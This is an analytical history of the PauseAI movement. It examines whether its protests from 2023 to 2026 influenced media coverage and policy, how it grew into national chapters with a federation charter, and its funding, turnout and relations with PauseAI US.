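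The signatories' commitments were modest compared with the risks they acknowledged. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, while each country would write its own policies, which could differ according to its laws and circumstances. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to test their models and be open about their plans. They also said regulation should be proportionate and "pro-innovation", and agreed to meet again in 2024.

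PauseAI got the meeting it had asked for, with China present, but the meeting produced nothing that would slow down a training run. The declaration includes no threshold, inspections or penalties, and it does not contain the word "extinction". It relies mainly on testing models, which Meindertsma considered inadequate.

Meindertsma considered the declaration a small first step and argued that the world needed binding international treaties. He pointed to the success of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and of the ban on blinding laser weapons.

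The ozone example supports his phrase "first step" quite well. Governments began in 1985 with a convention that, much like the Bletchley Declaration, mostly committed them to research and cooperation, and they agreed on binding limits two years later. The Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which resembles PauseAI's proposal to control chips. But manufacturers could develop substitutes for the chemicals, and few armies thought they needed blinding lasers. By contrast, governments and companies expect enormous wealth and military power from frontier AI, and nobody has a substitute for it.

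### When the story stopped being new

Around December 2023, Meindertsma said that journalists had basically ignored the later protests. PauseAI's own list of media coverage supports this. It includes reports on the Brussels protest in May 2023 and on a protest at OpenAI in February 2024, but on no protest in between.

He exaggerated a little. New Scientist and Rowley reported on Bletchley, and Foot had previewed the October protest. But Foot and Rowley wrote for papers in the same small London newspaper group, so for much of this period the publisher that covered PauseAI most consistently was a local one.

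Meindertsma's explanation for the later protests drawing less attention was that a group demanding a pause was no longer a new story. That is surely part of the reason, but PauseAI also made these protests easy to ignore by sending out similar press releases for similar small gatherings, two of them at the same ministry within a week. The Bletchley protest got attention because journalists were already there for the summit, as they had been at University College London for Altman. In February, the protesters at OpenAI had a new objection because the company had just relaxed its rules on military use.

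The loss of coverage was a serious problem for Meindertsma's approach. He thought protests worked mainly because journalists and social media spread them, which got people talking about the subject. Without coverage, 20 protesters could reach only passersby. He found them interested and friendly, but their number was limited.

PauseAI responded by putting more effort into recruitment. Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that the group was now concentrating on "growing the movement", that some volunteers were making YouTube videos, and that protests were only a small part of its work. PauseAI also built a map of local groups and a web tool that helps people write to their politicians.

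He also wanted recruits from outside the technology industry, which may have required a different message. *Go Mobilize*, an essay on what pause campaigners could learn from the protests against genetically modified crops, advises emphasising injustice, because reasoned arguments about risk do not mobilise the public. It also suggests looking for allies among artists. Stewart had told Foot in October that "fear and injustice" motivated him, but PauseAI's press releases were still almost entirely about risk.

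After Bletchley, PauseAI did not protest again until 12 February 2024. It was the longest gap since the group had started.

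## Whether the 2023 protests had any effect

Meindertsma expected protests to work indirectly, through coverage that got people talking. He told Clearer Thinking that this "can help shape the narrative, in a way". Once enough people were talking, politicians would be able to do things that would have looked eccentric before. He barely explained this last step, but it mattered most because he thought the public already supported drastic measures and politicians were ignoring them.

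PauseAI's volunteer guide, *Organizing a protest*, fits this theory. It tells volunteers to "get as much media attention as possible" and to offer journalists interviews at the protest.

Each step should leave evidence. If protests lead to coverage, journalists should publish articles they would not otherwise have written. If coverage gets people talking, opinion or online discussion should shift afterwards, ideally more among people who saw the coverage than among those who didn't. And if that talk makes it easier for politicians to act, a minister or lawmaker should do something they had previously refused to do, and preferably say why.

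### Coverage, conversation and ten letters

The first step worked for about a week. Volpicelli wrote his Politico article because Meindertsma invited him to a protest. The reports from University College London are weaker evidence of an effect, since the reporters had come to see Altman. PauseAI's *Press Materials & Media Coverage*, a fuller version of its press list, adds a few British reports, including two on the protest at DeepMind and one on Bletchley Park, all three from local papers. The Dutch entries include interviews in the national newspaper NRC and in De Groene Amsterdammer. Journalists can interview an activist without a protest, although they may have heard of him through the protests.

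Nobody seems to have measured whether this coverage changed what people thought, and any effect was probably too small to detect. The essay on genetically modified crops, which advised pause campaigners to talk about injustice, reported little change in opinion after the release of ChatGPT. In one study of Twitter posts, people became more aware of AI but no more hostile to it, and responses to a regular YouGov survey on robots barely changed. If a product with 100 million users had so little effect on attitudes, a few articles about five protesters can't have had much.

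Media coverage could still plausibly persuade an individual reader. In an experiment by the Existential Risk Observatory, Barten's organisation, people who saw media coverage of extinction risk from AI became more likely to support a pause. PauseAI's problem was that too few people saw anything about it.

Evidence on whether public support gives politicians room to act comes mainly from Petillo, the volunteer who later led PauseAI's onboarding. In 2025 he told Into AI Safety about a lobbyist in Washington who kept meeting lawmakers who agreed with him and then did nothing. When the lobbyist asked what it would take for them to lead on the issue, they said they wanted to know that their constituents would support them. One said ten letters from the district within a week would make a difference. Petillo had heard a similar number from a state legislator.

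A politician can say this without having to act on it, and Petillo admitted that nobody had promised anything specific. But if the number is even roughly right, it is encouraging for a small group, though it is also a reason to doubt that small protests are effective. Twenty people can easily write ten letters, but if twenty people from all over London hold a protest, only one or two may live in any given constituency, and their member of Parliament will never know they took part.

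### The summit that came two weeks later

The AI Safety Summit is the best candidate for a success. On 23 May 2023, PauseAI asked governments to hold a summit, and Britain announced one 15 days later.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 April | Twelve members of the European Parliament call for a global AI summit |
| 19 to 21 May | G7 leaders meet in Hiroshima and discuss AI |
| 23 May | PauseAI asks for a summit at its Brussels protest |
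| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June | Britain announces its summit |
| 8 June | PauseAI asks British politicians for a summit in Parliament Square |

European lawmakers had called for an AI summit before PauseAI did. According to The Hindu's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023), five weeks before PauseAI's protest they asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene one. They wanted governments to agree on principles for developing and controlling very powerful AI.

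The pause letter did not stop any training run, but within three weeks lawmakers cited it while asking for a summit. In their statement, the members of the European Parliament (2023) disagreed with some of the letter's "more alarmist statements" but agreed with its core message that AI needed political attention. Similar evidence is missing for PauseAI.

The British government was also acting on AI risk before PauseAI could have influenced it. The day after the Brussels protest, Sunak and the three chief executives discussed risks, including "existential threats", and possible international collaboration on safety and regulation. UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the official account, describes Britain as "well placed to lead the international discussion" and refers to what the G7 had already agreed. The idea of a summit would have fitted easily into that conversation,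 so it need not have come from Politico.

The UK government's announcement of the summit, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists the G7, Sunak's meeting with the chief executives, and the experts' warning of the week before as influences. It quotes Hassabis and Amodei welcoming the plan but does not mention any protesters.

Outside observers also pointed to the experts. On the day of the announcement, Sanchez Graells wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* (2023) that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were panicking shortly after the extinction statement.

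Sunak also had his own motives. A few days after the announcement, he said in the UK Government's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. In *'This is his climate change'*, a former government adviser told Titcomb (2023) that Sunak had settled on AI as his legacy. Titcomb also listed the people around Sunak: Hogarth, Clifford and a handful of research organisations that included the Center for AI Safety. Most of these appointments came after the announcement, so they don't explain it, but they show whom Downing Street was listening to.

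In November, Clifford gave Parliament another reason why Sunak had held the summit when he did. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and Clifford expected the models of 2024 to have had between 10 and 100 times that investment, with capabilities nobody could predict. He described the summer as "the calm before the storm", according to the transcript in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

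Governments rarely credit protesters, so the protesters' absence from all these accounts proves little by itself. The location and timing of the protests are stronger evidence that they did not lead to the summit. In May PauseAI protested in Brussels, addressing its request to governments in general and the EU in particular. Its London protesters were outside DeepMind. The first protest on PauseAI's list that asked British politicians for a summit took place on 8 June, the day after they announced it.

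PauseAI may have added a little to the general alarm that made a summit attractive, but the extinction statement surely added far more. The summit would almost certainly have happened even if Meindertsma had not protested.

Even if the protests deserved full credit for the summit, its results were mixed. Clifford told the committee that in the summer his team would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. They got the declaration, a scientific report to be chaired by Bengio, two further summits, and an agreement under which nine developers would let governments test their next models before release. The testing agreement came closest to constraining the companies, but it applied to finished models, which Meindertsma thought was too late, and China was not part of it.

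### Protests that did change policy

European activists had earlier achieved something close to a pause on genetically modified crops. An essay on that campaign is based on 70 to 80 hours spent on the literature and a survey of six historians, with about ten more hours spent on lessons for AI. Its author disclosed having taken part in several AI protests.

In the mid-1980s most Europeans had never heard of genetic modification. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to it rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece. Several countries banned modified crops that the EU had approved, and supermarkets took modified ingredients off their shelves. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new modified crops, which began a moratorium that lasted several years.

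The protests were often small, and the essay's author found no marches of tens of thousands. Activists dressed as superheroes occupied the headquarters of Monsanto, the largest seed company, and others protested naked at a World Food Summit. The small size of these protests is encouraging for PauseAI. The author considered the UCL protest a similar case, in which a few people got a lot of coverage.

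But the activists had two advantages that PauseAI lacked. First, two events unrelated to modified crops happened to help them. Mad cow disease became a scandal in March 1996, just as the first modified crops arrived, and scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly the following February. Both events made people distrust what scientists and regulators were doing to food and animals. Second, the activists had allies in government, including Green parties, while no party in power wanted an AI pause. The author therefore thought that AI protests could make people more worried but were unlikely to bring about a pause soon.

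It is hard to generalize from this case because the protesters won. Plenty of movements with superhero costumes and sympathetic politicians have lost, and a study of one success can't separate the effect of the protesters' actions from the effect of mad cow disease. The author chose the case because modified crops, like AI in 2023, had caused no obvious disaster. That is a reasonable basis for comparison, but it doesn't show how likely such protests are to succeed.

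In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), the economist Andreas Madestam and three colleagues used rainfall to isolate the effect of turnout at protests. They studied the rallies that the Tea Party, an American movement against taxes and government spending, held across the country on 15 April 2009. Comparing large rallies with small ones would be misleading, because places with many protesters presumably had many sympathetic voters anyway. But rain keeps people at home, and whether it falls on a particular day does not depend on local politics.

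Places that stayed dry had larger rallies and, later, stronger local groups. Republicans also did better there in the 2010 elections, gaining well over one extra vote for each extra protester. Members of Congress whose districts had large rallies voted more conservatively afterwards. Protest turnout therefore caused political change that lasted more than a year, at least in this case.

This is much better evidence than a case study, but it is little help in judging a protest by five people in Brussels. The Tea Party rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people on one day, and a major party was ready to receive their votes. Nobody in Europe could vote for a pause in 2023. The finding about local groups is more useful to PauseAI, because it suggests that a protest's main effect may be on what its participants do next.

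Coverage does not depend much on turnout. In April 2023 the British climate group Extinction Rebellion held four days of peaceful protest in London, attended by an estimated 60,000 people. The Conversation's *A single radical gets more media coverage than thousands of marchers* compares it with disruptive protests by a few activists from other groups around the same time. One Just Stop Oil protest got the group's spokesperson onto Good Morning Britain, GB News and TalkTV. Extinction Rebellion had given up disrupting the public that January, while Just Stop Oil and Animal Rising carried on because they thought disruption was the best way to get into the news (Scheuch, Ortiz and colleagues, 2024, *The power of protest in the media*).

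PauseAI depended on coverage too, but its code of conduct ruled out this way of getting it.

### People who share the worry but dislike the protests

Some of the firmest opposition to public campaigning comes from people who also fear that AI could cause extinction. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Don't associate AI safety with activism*, argues that activists have "an aura of evil about them" that will damage researchers' reputations by association. A PauseAI protester pictured in the post holding a hammer replied that Britain has a large protest almost every week. The protester added that people who agree with a cause tend to feel vaguely positive about its protesters, those who disagree feel vaguely negative, and both mostly argue about the cause. In the protester's experience, most people thought nothing worse of PauseAI than that it was naive.

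The complaint and the reply are each based on one person's impressions. PauseAI's protests are also a poor example of activism that offends people, because they were polite and few passers-by would think five programmers with placards were evil.

Another worry is that the public will take up the cause and ruin it. Petillo said it was common in AI safety before 2023 to think that the subject was too complicated for most people, and that they might demand something useless or harmful if they got involved. He had similar fears when he went to PauseAI's server. The people who started the protests answered that the basic idea is easy to understand, and that everyone should have a say in something that affects everyone.

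The answer about having a say is a good one, but it doesn't address the risk that a large movement turns against AI in general, or that one political party adopts it and the other rejects it. PauseAI's leaders now list both among the ways their movement could fail, and they try to avoid them by staying nonpartisan and keeping to one demand. In 2023 this danger was theoretical, because there was no large movement.

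The objection about access is more practical. Researchers who advise governments or work inside AI companies need the trust of people there, and noisy allies could damage that trust. Many people at the AI companies worried about safety, whereas campaigners against modified crops had no such allies at Monsanto to lose. The essay treats this objection as serious enough to warn against confrontational tactics.

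The protests do not seem to have led the British government to exclude people concerned about AI risk in 2023. PauseAI's supporters protested at DeepMind in May, and Hassabis was in Downing Street two days later. By the autumn, Bengio and the Center for AI Safety were advising the government's taskforce. The protests may have been too small either to bring about a summit or to get anyone excluded from one.

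### Accelerationists

The loudest hostility came from effective accelerationism (e/acc), a loose online movement whose members want AI to develop as fast as possible. Meindertsma encountered it mostly on Twitter. He tried to present the movement's case fairly on the podcast, and split it into two arguments.

The more common criticism is that AI poses no catastrophic risk, so PauseAI is frightening people about nothing. Meindertsma called this "hopelessly naive", since AI could help people hack computers or build biological weapons even if it never escaped anyone's control. His reply rebuts the claim that there is no risk at all, but it is less effective against the view that the risk is small and the benefits are large, which is more reasonable and probably more common.

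The second argument is that if everyone had a superintelligent AI, no government or company could dominate the rest. Meindertsma thought such a world would be very unstable, because someone would use their AI to seize territory or disable the others, eventually leaving a single AI dominant. Greenberg could imagine a stable version if people first learned how to stop the systems from causing harm. Meindertsma replied that this was a reason for accelerationists to support a pause, during which people could work out how to share the power safely.

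The start-up world had a similar complaint, with an industry lobbyist telling Titcomb that talk of existential risk was producing "regulatory capture" because a licensing system would suit OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic better than their smaller rivals. This is a fair objection to licences but a strange one to make to PauseAI, whose proposed ban on models beyond GPT-4 would have affected those three companies first. However, PauseAI also proposed an approval rule for far smaller models, which would have burdened the rivals too.

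### How far the idea had spread by late 2026

By 2026, people who would never have joined the protest on Rue Montoyer were asking for AI to slow down. In July, the company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Amodei called for a slowdown in September. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he set out a plan under which governments could block risky training and companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

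Amodei's proposal is closer to PauseAI's position than anything a frontier lab's chief executive proposed in 2023, but he opposes a general pause. His waiting period would have an end date, like the one in the pause letter, and much of his plan would let development continue under supervision.

The American public also wants AI to slow down but not stop, as the CBS News poll had found. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly.

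None of this can be traced to PauseAI. The polls are especially weak evidence of its influence, because a YouGov survey in April 2023, before PauseAI had held a protest, already found that more than half of Americans would support a pause on some kinds of AI development. Varying the question made little difference. The people whose views have clearly changed since then work in the industry, and the obvious explanation is that they watched their own systems get better at AI research.

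PauseAI's own experience suggests that politicians still had little room to act nearly three years after the Brussels protest. By PauseAI's account, the Belgian member Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position at its conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, but asked for more public support. The protests were meant to create that public pressure.

A more modest defence of the early protests is that they kept a group together until an event changed public opinion. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germans protested in huge numbers partly because they had a strong anti-nuclear movement to organise them, while countries without one saw little protest. On this view, the 2023 protests could be worthwhile even if they changed no one's mind at the time. Sceptics answer that big protests usually follow big news, whether or not anyone held small ones beforehand.

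In September 2026, after the heads of several large AI companies warned about superintelligence over a weekend, PauseAI held a rally in Berlin within days. Having an organisation in place clearly helped it respond quickly, but did less for turnout, judging by the headline of the report in the Walsroder Zeitung, *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026) ("Why worry about AI drives only a few people onto the streets").

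## From one online group to national chapters

PauseAI could hold its Berlin rally within days because it had a national chapter in Germany. A national chapter is a PauseAI group that runs its own work in one country under the shared name and rules. In its first months, PauseAI had little more than a Discord server and whichever supporters lived near the relevant ministry. By June 2026, it had more than fifteen national groups, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer.

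### One volunteer and a weekly call

A chapter usually began when one person from the international server started handing out flyers or writing to politicians in their own country, found a few others, and set up a weekly call and a separate Discord server. If the calls continued, the group might hold a protest or meet a member of parliament. Most of these volunteers had never organised anything. When they first met at a conference in June 2025, some had been running a small organisation for half a year, while others still felt awkward telling their families about AI risk.

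PauseAI Global, the international organisation, handles newsletter sign-ups and introduces newcomers to the work. National groups can apply for its microgrants, though PauseAI encourages them to raise their own money. PauseAI says a microgrant is typically under €2,000, enough to hire a room or pay for a small survey.

PauseAI's leaders justify building local groups partly with research on earlier movements. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely than those who dropped out to know other participants and to have organised before. People make such friends more easily in a group that meets in their city than on an online server. The comparison is loose because handing out flyers about AI is not dangerous, so people may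 need less encouragement from friends to do it.

### How Germany founds a local group

Benjamin Schmidt, who co-leads the German chapter, gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist. According to the Walsroder Zeitung, he had long thought superintelligence was possible, but at least 50 years away and a problem for other people. He changed his mind around 2024 while looking into AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. GPT-4 had changed Meindertsma's mind in much the same way.

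The German chapter has a fixed procedure for starting a group in a new city:

1. A local leader comes forward from among the volunteers, or the chapter finds one through effective altruism and AI safety groups.
2. A volunteer who works full time on local groups plans a first event with the people there, travels to the city, and helps them hand out flyers and advertise online.
3. After the event, the group joins a monthly call with the other local groups, and the chapter starts tracking its performance.
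4. The chapter offers topics and activities for later meetings, though many groups try their own ideas, which the chapter copies if they work.
5. The chapter makes sure the group can continue if its leader has to leave.

The fifth step addresses the most common weakness of young groups: many depended on one or two people and could end when those people got busy or moved away. Some groups did end, but it is unclear how many, so outsiders cannot say how often the German method succeeds.

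Even Britain's chapter, one of the strongest, long depended on one person. Joseph Miller, the research engineer who stood outside DeepMind with Alistair Stewart in May 2023, now directs PauseAI UK. In *One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026), he recalled that he had largely run the chapter by himself until about a year earlier. When a reader asked why the London protest of February 2025 had been unusually small, he answered that he had been busy and had put far less work into that protest.

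PauseAI Global sets modest targets for its national chapters. It asks their leaders to meet the organising director every month, and it asks small chapters, which it defines as those with up to 20 active people, to aim for at least five sign-ups a month. Some of the more than fifteen national groups may therefore have only a handful of volunteers.

### Thirteen countries in May 2024

On 13 May 2024, shortly before the AI summit in Seoul that followed the one at Bletchley Park, volunteers protested in thirteen countries. PauseAI names the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway among them. The final list for the previous international protest, in October 2023, had six countries. For the French summit in February 2025, PauseAI added Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

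A chapter needs people every week rather than for a single afternoon's protest, and PauseAI did not report having chapters in thirteen countries until a September 2025 newsletter. The same newsletter put its membership at over 600, although its Discord server had more than 2,000 accounts, so PauseAI was evidently no longer counting everyone who had joined the server as a member.

By early 2026 PauseAI listed chapter leaders in much of Europe and in Nigeria, Kenya, Australia and Canada. It had none in Asia, and that summer it was still only making contacts there. This is a serious gap for a group whose demand depends on China. PauseAI hopes that visible support in many countries will weaken the argument that rival countries will never stop. But a campaign group would struggle to put public pressure on the Chinese government, and fifteen chapters in other countries can't do it for them.

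### PauseCon

PauseAI held its first conference for organisers, PauseCon, in London in June 2025. About 60 volunteers came to learn how to organise and talk to the public. They also handed out flyers and protested outside DeepMind, which PauseAI accused of breaking the safety commitments it had made to governments.

PauseAI UK followed this up in August with an open letter to Demis Hassabis, which more than 60 British politicians signed. Time reported that DeepMind had not let the government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months later, the company gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Miller points to this sequence, which is a more specific example of a possible effect than anything from 2023, but DeepMind might have given the institute early access without the letter.

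The second PauseCon was planned for Brussels in December 2025 but was held there from 21 to 23 February 2026. One of the volunteers from London, Didier Coeurnelle, had offered to fund it. Around 80 people from fifteen countries attended. On the last day, they held their conference in the European Parliament and then protested on the square outside, beside a large black box representing AI systems nobody understands. PauseAI asked the EU to start negotiations for a global treaty. On Rue Montoyer, it had similarly asked for a summit.

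Most of the roughly 100 protesters had probably come for the conference. Within weeks, though, some of the participants had founded PauseAI Belgium.

### The missing Dutch chapter

PauseAI began in Utrecht, but its list of chapter leaders from early 2026 has no entry for the Netherlands. Meindertsma, Barten and van den Ingh sit on the international board instead. Their foundation, Stichting PauseAI, is the legal body of PauseAI Global, and PauseAI dates it to 13 February 2024. Perhaps the people who would have led a Dutch chapter were busy running the international organisation.

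A protest in Amsterdam in December 2025 targeted the Dutch government and ASML, but there is hardly any public record of it. ASML was a logical target because frontier AI depends on its machines. Two months later, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, argued in the European Parliament that Europe does not have to create leverage over AI because "it already exists" in those machines and the German optics inside them (PauseAI published the remarks).

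If he is right, Dutch politicians matter more to a pause than politicians in most other countries, so the lack of a strong Dutch chapter looks like a strategic mistake, or at least bad luck.

### A chief executive and a charter

Until late 2025, a leadership group of around twenty people set PauseAI's direction, and different members turned up to each meeting. Most coordination took place on Discord. This arrangement suited a group of volunteers with no money, but someone who missed a meeting could easily lose track of what the others had decided.

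In September 2025, PauseAI, which had said in 2023 that it had no sponsors, announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute and advertised four paid jobs. The institute had published the pause letter without giving its signatories anything more to do, and it was now funding a group that organized further action.

Fournes took over as chief executive in December 2025. He had worked in deep learning, the branch of AI behind language models, for about ten years, and then spent two years building PauseAI France full time without pay. Meindertsma stayed on as chairman of the board, to which Fournes reports. A small paid executive team replaced the group of twenty. According to PauseAI, Fournes is responsible for strategy and the budget, Irina Tavera for volunteers and chapters, and Jonathan Moody for communications. Senior volunteers and chapter leaders can give their views through an advisory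 council.

The new team moved decisions off Discord and into a shared database, on the principle that anything not written down does not exist. It also wrote a Federation Charter, in which PauseAI Global describes itself as a network of groups that share a mission, values and a message. Each chapter uses the PauseAI name under a licence that PauseAI Global can withdraw.

| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
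| Mission, values, public positions and code of conduct | PauseAI Global |
| Use of the name | PauseAI Global, by licence |
| International campaigns | PauseAI Global coordinates, and chapters choose which politicians to write to |
| Major press requests | PauseAI Global's communications director |
| National strategy, events and lobbying | The chapter |
| Legal body, website and fundraising | Usually the chapter |

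PauseAI US is outside this arrangement and operates independently.

### What the licence can and can't do

The charter addresses a problem that PauseAI had from its first summer, when its volunteers asked for a national pause at one ministry and a global one at another. Chapters may now add to the shared positions but not contradict them. The leadership also worries that a chapter might turn against technology in general, or that a violent group might adopt the name. A licence would let the leadership cut off such a group quickly.

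In September 2025 PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from its public statement because some readers took it to mean that a pause would be short. PauseAI also says in its charter that it is "not asking for AI development to stop permanently". Both positions are consistent with a pause that lasts until AI is safe. But PauseAI accepts that AI might never become safe, and a chapter leader who is asked about this will have to choose whether to emphasise that the pause may be long or that it is not meant to be permanent.

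The charter's downsides fall on the volunteers. A chapter that has spent years building a following could lose its name, and PauseAI Global plans to control the web domains and social media accounts too. The advisory council can object but doesn't make the decisions, and volunteers can't vote the board out. PauseAI's leaders say they don't want to micromanage chapters, and they probably mean it, since their team is too small to run chapters in fifteen countries.

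PauseAI Global also has less power over a strong chapter than the licence suggests. The threat of withdrawing the licence works best against small groups, which can do the least damage. PauseAI France, by contrast, has more than 100 paying members and its own staff. It founded ten local groups in the first half of 2026 and got candidates in municipal elections to sign pledges on AI safety. If PauseAI Global withdrew its licence, the French volunteers could carry on under another name, and the federation would lose its most successful chapter.

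Letting chapters choose their own projects has been productive so far. The German chapter briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and got 152 professors to sign a call for limits on AI. PauseAI UK built an online platform where volunteers choose tasks, and PauseAI Global is considering it for everyone else. Central coordination has also had some success. For the Indian AI summit in February 2026, twelve chapters ran a joint campaign with a tool that lets people email their representatives in under a minute, and supporters in fourteen countries sent thousands of emails. An American lawmaker told a lobbyist that ten letters would matter. The lawmaker may have meant letters that took more effort to write, but PauseAI thinks politicians mostly count the messages they get.

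### Under $600,000 in three years

By June 2026 PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since its founding, or under $200,000 a year on average. It spent little of this early on, because nearly everyone was a volunteer. In an undated funding plan from before it hired an organising director, PauseAI reported about €90,000 in the bank and more than €40,000 paid out in microgrants. Even after the institute's grant, PauseAI held a December appeal for €21,000 to support ten volunteers through 2026, or €175 a month each.

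Salaries changed this, and by 2026 PauseAI UK alone was costing about £100,000 a year. PauseAI Global had always paid for it, but under the federation chapters were supposed to raise their own money, and Global could fund the British one only until the end of June. In an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors pledge money to projects, PauseAI UK said it had enough left for about three months of minimal spending. It had raised around £13,000 from individuals in two months. At that rate, donations would cover more than three quarters of its normal costs, but first appeals tend to reach the most loyal supporters, who may not give as much again. Nobody had yet made an offer on the site.

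PauseAI Global was in a similar position. In June it expected to run out of money in October 2026 and wanted at least $300,000 a year to keep its executive team and hold two conferences. With $1 million it would hire more organisers, start chapters in Asia and appoint a policy director. It had advertised that job the previous September, so either it hired nobody or the person it hired did not stay.

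October passed, and the public record doesn't make clear whether PauseAI Global found the money. PauseAI held its largest rally in November, but this doesn't show that Global was funded, because PauseAI UK organised the rally and the federation was meant to let chapters survive without money from the centre. New supporters may have helped Global raise money. Public alarm about AI rose sharply in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and it is usually easier to raise money for a campaign that is in the news.

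### From a few dozen marchers to about a thousand

London has the best series of turnout figures, because PauseAI has protested there every year since 2023.

| Date | Place | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Google DeepMind | 2 |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind | A few dozen |
| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross, with other groups | About 300 |
| 21 November 2026 | BBC headquarters to Downing Street | Several hundred to about 1,000 |

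PauseAI called the June 2025 protest the largest ever held about AI safety. It may have been, as the others were small. Some campaigners lost patience with this kind of protest. That September, three people went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and DeepMind. PauseAI said it was not behind the strikes but had "a huge amount of respect" for the strikers. This response distanced PauseAI from a tactic that might put off moderate supporters, while gaining it a little of the publicity.

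The march in February 2026 went past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause, a request it had first made in October 2023. Hassabis had by then said he would support one in principle.

Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that 300 people were at the march at its peak. Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the harm AI already does, organised it jointly with PauseAI UK and counted 500 people over the whole day. Miller thought the two groups had brought equal numbers. When a reader suggested counting only 150 people for PauseAI, he replied that this was a bit low because many had come for both groups, and that the total was very uncertain.

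The marchers also wanted different things. Transformer met illustrators who were angry that AI companies had used their work, and many people who were worried about data centres and water. Fournes told the crowd that they had all reached the same conclusion, to "slow down". That is a weaker demand than the one in PauseAI's charter, and closer to what the public tells pollsters. A coalition can draw a large crowd more easily than a single-issue group can, but a politician watching this one would have had trouble telling how many people wanted a pause.

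In September PauseAI UK briefly had the opposite problem, with far more supporters than it could have expected. Tens of thousands of people signed up within days, according to Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026), and the chapter protested at the gates of Downing Street. Foot dates the protest to Tuesday 15 September, while IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates it to the Wednesday.

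PauseAI UK organised the November march itself. Probably the most reliable report, *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, puts the turnout only in the hundreds. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, puts it at about a thousand. It also quotes a marcher who compared a ban on superintelligence to the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as Meindertsma had done after Bletchley. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) also reports around 1,000 and adds that PauseAI called the march its largest rally. None of the three explains how the marchers were counted, so the turnout can only be estimated as several hundred, perhaps a thousand.

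Miller had estimated in the spring that attendance was doubling about every seven months, though he warned against taking the number seriously. From 300 in February, that trend would give a little over 700 in late November, which is within the reported range. But the public alarm of September came in between, so the march is weak evidence of how fast the chapter would have grown in a quiet year. If at least 20,000 people signed up in September and 1,000 marched, at most one in twenty of those who signed up came.

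Even fewer people volunteer regularly. Before the surge, Miller counted about 20 people who spent more than three hours a month working behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably come to an event. His goal was 10,000 dedicated volunteers, and he gave himself a 20 per cent chance of reaching it before AI transforms the world, or about 50 per cent with a staff of ten.

On 5 December 2026, Pull the Plug marched from the BBC to Downing Street with the climate group Extinction Rebellion. PauseAI UK had taken the same route two weeks earlier. Mills reports that hundreds of people marched behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and that data centres were among their main complaints. A joint march might have been bigger, but PauseAI's leaders were wary of a movement against AI in general, and their November march put their own demand first.

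## PauseAI US, the separate American organisation

PauseAI US is a separate nonprofit in California that campaigns in the United States, where companies train most frontier models. PauseAI's federation does not cover the country. PauseAI US shares much of its history with PauseAI Global, but Holly Elmore runs it with separate staff and funding. Around the beginning of September 2026, PauseAI Global publicly withdrew its support for her leadership.

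### Elmore's case for talking to the public

Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, where she also organised effective altruists for several years. She then studied wild animal welfare at the think tank Rethink Priorities. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she says she had been hearing about AI safety through effective altruism for ten years. She meant roughly the same thing by a pause as Meindertsma did, which was an indefinite global halt to training runs much larger than those so far.

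The pause letter prompted Elmore to act, as it had him. In *Holly Elmore*, her profile for the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the letter, she writes that she then saw an approach "that wasn't being tried". She argued that AI endangers everyone, that ordinary people can understand why, and that campaigners should therefore tell them directly. Most people in AI safety preferred to advise governments or work with AI companies, and Elmore thought this had made them timid. By 2025 she was accusing effective altruists of caring more about belonging to a technology elite than about what happens to the world.

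One of them answered with the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that society may get only one real chance at a pause, and would waste it by pausing before AI is speeding up its own development. Elmore replied in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* that nobody can time a demand so precisely, and that a pause gets more popular as more people hear about it. She added that Shulman had told her he objected only to countries or companies pausing alone. The other commenter then quoted Shulman at length as saying that he was open to a binding agreement among the great powers, but that an early pause was far down his list of requests to policymakers.

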